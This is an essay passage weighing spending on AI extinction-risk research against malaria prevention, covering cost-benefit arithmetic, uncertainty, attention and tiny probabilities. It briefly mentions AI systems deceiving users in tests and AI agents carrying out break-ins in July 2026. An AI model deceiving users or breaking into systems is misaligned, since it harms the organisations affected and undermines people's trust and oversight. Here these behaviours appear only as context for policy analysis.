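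Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. They also think the argument from future generations would justify too much, since it would require people alive now to make extreme sacrifices that a democratic government could not impose. The corrected version of Jones's calculation supports them if the risk is several per cent, but at 1 per cent the result depends on how much the first dollars spent reduce the risk.

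### A billion dollars for malaria

Spending on AI safety can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. Treated mosquito nets and preventive medicines save children's lives very cheaply. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has in recent years estimated that its main recommended programmes prevent a death for roughly $3,000 to $5,500, with nets towards the upper end. The figure varies a lot between countries and changes as GiveWell revises its estimates, but $5,000 is a reasonable round number.

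At that price, $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. There are 8.2 billion people alive, so the same money spent on AI safety would save as many in expectation if it cut the risk of extinction by

200,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 = 0.0024 percentage points,

or about 1 in 41,000. At $3,000 a life, the reduction would have to be 0.0041 points. Counting years instead of deaths also raises the figure. Most people who die of malaria are small children, and if each child saved gains 66 years while the average person alive has 40 left, the AI spending would have to cut the risk by 0.004 points.

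Whether this is a lot to ask depends on how large the risk is to begin with.

| Risk of extinction from AI | Share of it that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 part in 4,100 |
| 1% | 1 part in 410 |
| 0.38% (the superforecasters' figure cited by Growiec and Prettner) | 1 part in 156 |
| 0.1% | 1 part in 41 |
| 0.0024% | All of it |

A billion dollars would pay for 2,000 researchers and their computing for a year, at $500,000 each. If the risk is 10 per cent, they would have to remove one part in 4,100 of it to justify the cost, and it is easy to believe that they could. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, they would have to remove more than 2 per cent of it, which is a lot to expect from a year's work.

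Jones's assumptions imply much less. In his main case, the first billion dollars cuts the risk by about 0.00001 percentage points, which saves about 900 lives worldwide in expectation, at $1.1 million each. That is over 200 times the cost of saving a life from malaria. He chose this level of effectiveness for illustration, and nobody has measured the real one, but the example shows that a programme can look promising by the standards of American policy and still do far less good per dollar than mosquito nets.

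The same is true of most things rich governments buy. An American agency that pays $10 million to prevent one death on the roads could save 2,000 children abroad with that money. Someone who objects to AI safety spending because preventing malaria saves lives more cheaply should object to most domestic safety spending too. For a government deciding how to protect its own citizens, the relevant test is much easier to pass. At $10 million a life, $1 billion has to save 100 Americans, which a cut of 0.00003 percentage points in extinction risk would do.

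Cheap ways to prevent malaria deaths also run out. The disease kills about 600,000 people a year, so $1 billion spent at $5,000 a life would prevent a third of the deaths. Beyond that, charities would have to reach more remote villages and families who are less likely to use bed nets, so saving each life would cost more. Malaria programmes could not spend $310 billion a year at anything close to $5,000 a life, though vaccines, clean water and other health programmes could use some of the money well.

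### How could anyone know what the AI money achieved?

The estimate for nets comes from randomised trials, in which nets cut child deaths from all causes by about 17 per cent. GiveWell then adjusts for how many people use the nets, how common malaria is in each place, and who would have had a net anyway. These adjustments involve judgement, but surveys and records can show whether they are badly wrong.

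AI safety spending has no such check. There is only one world to observe, so if it survives, nobody will know whether the research saved it or the danger was never real. Researchers can measure intermediate results, such as how often an AI system deceives its users in tests before and after a new training method. To estimate how much the method changes extinction risk, they would also have to know how likely deception is to lead to catastrophe, whether the method still works on more capable systems, whether companies would use it, and how soon someone else would have invented it.

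Forecasters can put numbers on these steps. Suppose a project has a 20 per cent chance of producing a useful method, companies have a 30 per cent chance of adopting it because of the project, and adoption would cut the extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.006 percentage points, so if the project costs $1 billion, it does more good than spending the same amount on malaria. If each of the three figures is double what it should be, the expected reduction is 0.00075 percentage points, and spending on malaria does far more good. AI experts' estimates often differ by much more than a factor of two.

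A programme meant to lower AI risk could even raise it. Training methods that make AI systems follow instructions more reliably also make them more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up development. If a programme has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only 0.002 points. That makes the programme slightly worse value than spending on malaria, even though it would probably lower the risk.

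Caution is also warranted because people choose projects whose estimates look good. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed projects would each cut the risk by 0.01 points and the rest would do nothing. A careful evaluator approves 80 per cent of the useful projects and 20 per cent of the others. Only eight of the 206 approved projects work, and the average reduction is about 0.0004 points, a sixth of what is needed if each project costs $1 billion. The evaluator can improve these odds by funding many small projects first and expanding those with results that other researchers can repeat.

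Nobody can show whether AI safety spending does more good than malaria prevention. Someone who puts the risk from AI at several per cent has good reason to think that the first few billion dollars spent on safety would do more good. Someone who puts it below 0.1 per cent should give to malaria charities, unless they count the benefits to future generations.

### Do speculative risks distract from certain harms?

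Like money, attention is limited. Some critics say that talk of extinction draws it away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud and invasions of privacy. On this view, warnings about a future superintelligence also help AI companies by making their products seem powerful and directing regulators towards problems that don't yet exist.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. All groups were much more worried about present harms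 than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and participants could say they were worried about everything. A legislature's time is limited. If a committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends eight on extinction, two are left for fraud and bias. Front-page space and research budgets are also limited, and the experiments did not test how legislators, editors or funders divide their time, space or money.

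Attention to one danger can also help with another. Rules that require companies to test their systems, report accidents and allow outside inspections would reveal both biased decisions and dangerous capabilities. The break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 harmed the organisations affected and were also a warning about more capable systems. The dangers compete more for money when spending addresses only one of them, as with research on controlling systems that don't exist yet, and the critics are right that this money has other uses.

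### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Counting future people makes AI safety look much better than malaria prevention, but it leads to strange conclusions. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom estimated that at least 10 million billion people could live on Earth if humanity survives for another billion years. If all of them count equally, $1 billion spent on AI safety would be expected to save as many lives as the same amount spent on malaria prevention if it cut extinction risk by just two billionths of a percentage point. Nobody could detect an effect that small, so almost any project with a story about saving the future would seem to deserve the money.

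Bostrom had himself illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story called *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable the next day. Pascal thinks he is almost certainly lying, so the mugger raises the promised reward until even a tiny chance of getting it is worth more, on average, than the wallet. Pascal hands over the wallet, which is plainly a mistake.

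One remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, but small risks add up. The United States has roughly one road death for every 8 million ten-mile drives, so someone following Buffon's rule would never fasten a seat belt, though the risk over 50,000 such drives is about 1 in 160. Similarly, a government that ignored every reduction smaller than 1 in 10,000 would reject a programme that cuts extinction risk by 1 in 41,000, even if a thousand such programmes would together cut it by 2.4 percentage points.

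Any other cut-off has a related problem, which the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have set out. Suppose you are certain to save a million lives, and someone offers you a 99.9 per cent chance of saving ten million instead. Most people would accept. They would probably also trade that for a chance a thousandth smaller of saving a hundred million. After 10,000 such trades, each of which looked sensible, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 22,000. To avoid this, you have to refuse one of the trades, and so turn down the chance to save ten times as many lives because of a tiny extra risk. Some philosophers conclude that we should accept every trade, and others that we should refuse one somewhere, even though no particular stopping point seems right.

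The case for spending on AI safety doesn't have to depend on such gambles. If only people alive now count, the spending needs to reduce the risk by 1 in 41,000 to match spending on malaria, and road safety officials routinely act on smaller risks than that. Many AI researchers believe the chance of catastrophe is 5 or 10 per cent, which is not a tiny probability. The objection is strong against someone who thinks the danger is negligible but wants to spend billions anyway because the future is so large.

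A low probability based on good evidence also deserves more trust than a guess. A lottery player can work out the odds from the number of tickets, while Pascal has only the mugger's word. If the mugger promises a thousand times as much, Pascal can reasonably become more than a thousand times as doubtful, and the larger promise then gives him no more reason to pay. Donors can likewise ask for stronger evidence for claims about AI as the claimed benefits grow. This would rule out a project whose only merit is the size of the future it might save, but not one that has already made AI systems easier to test or control.
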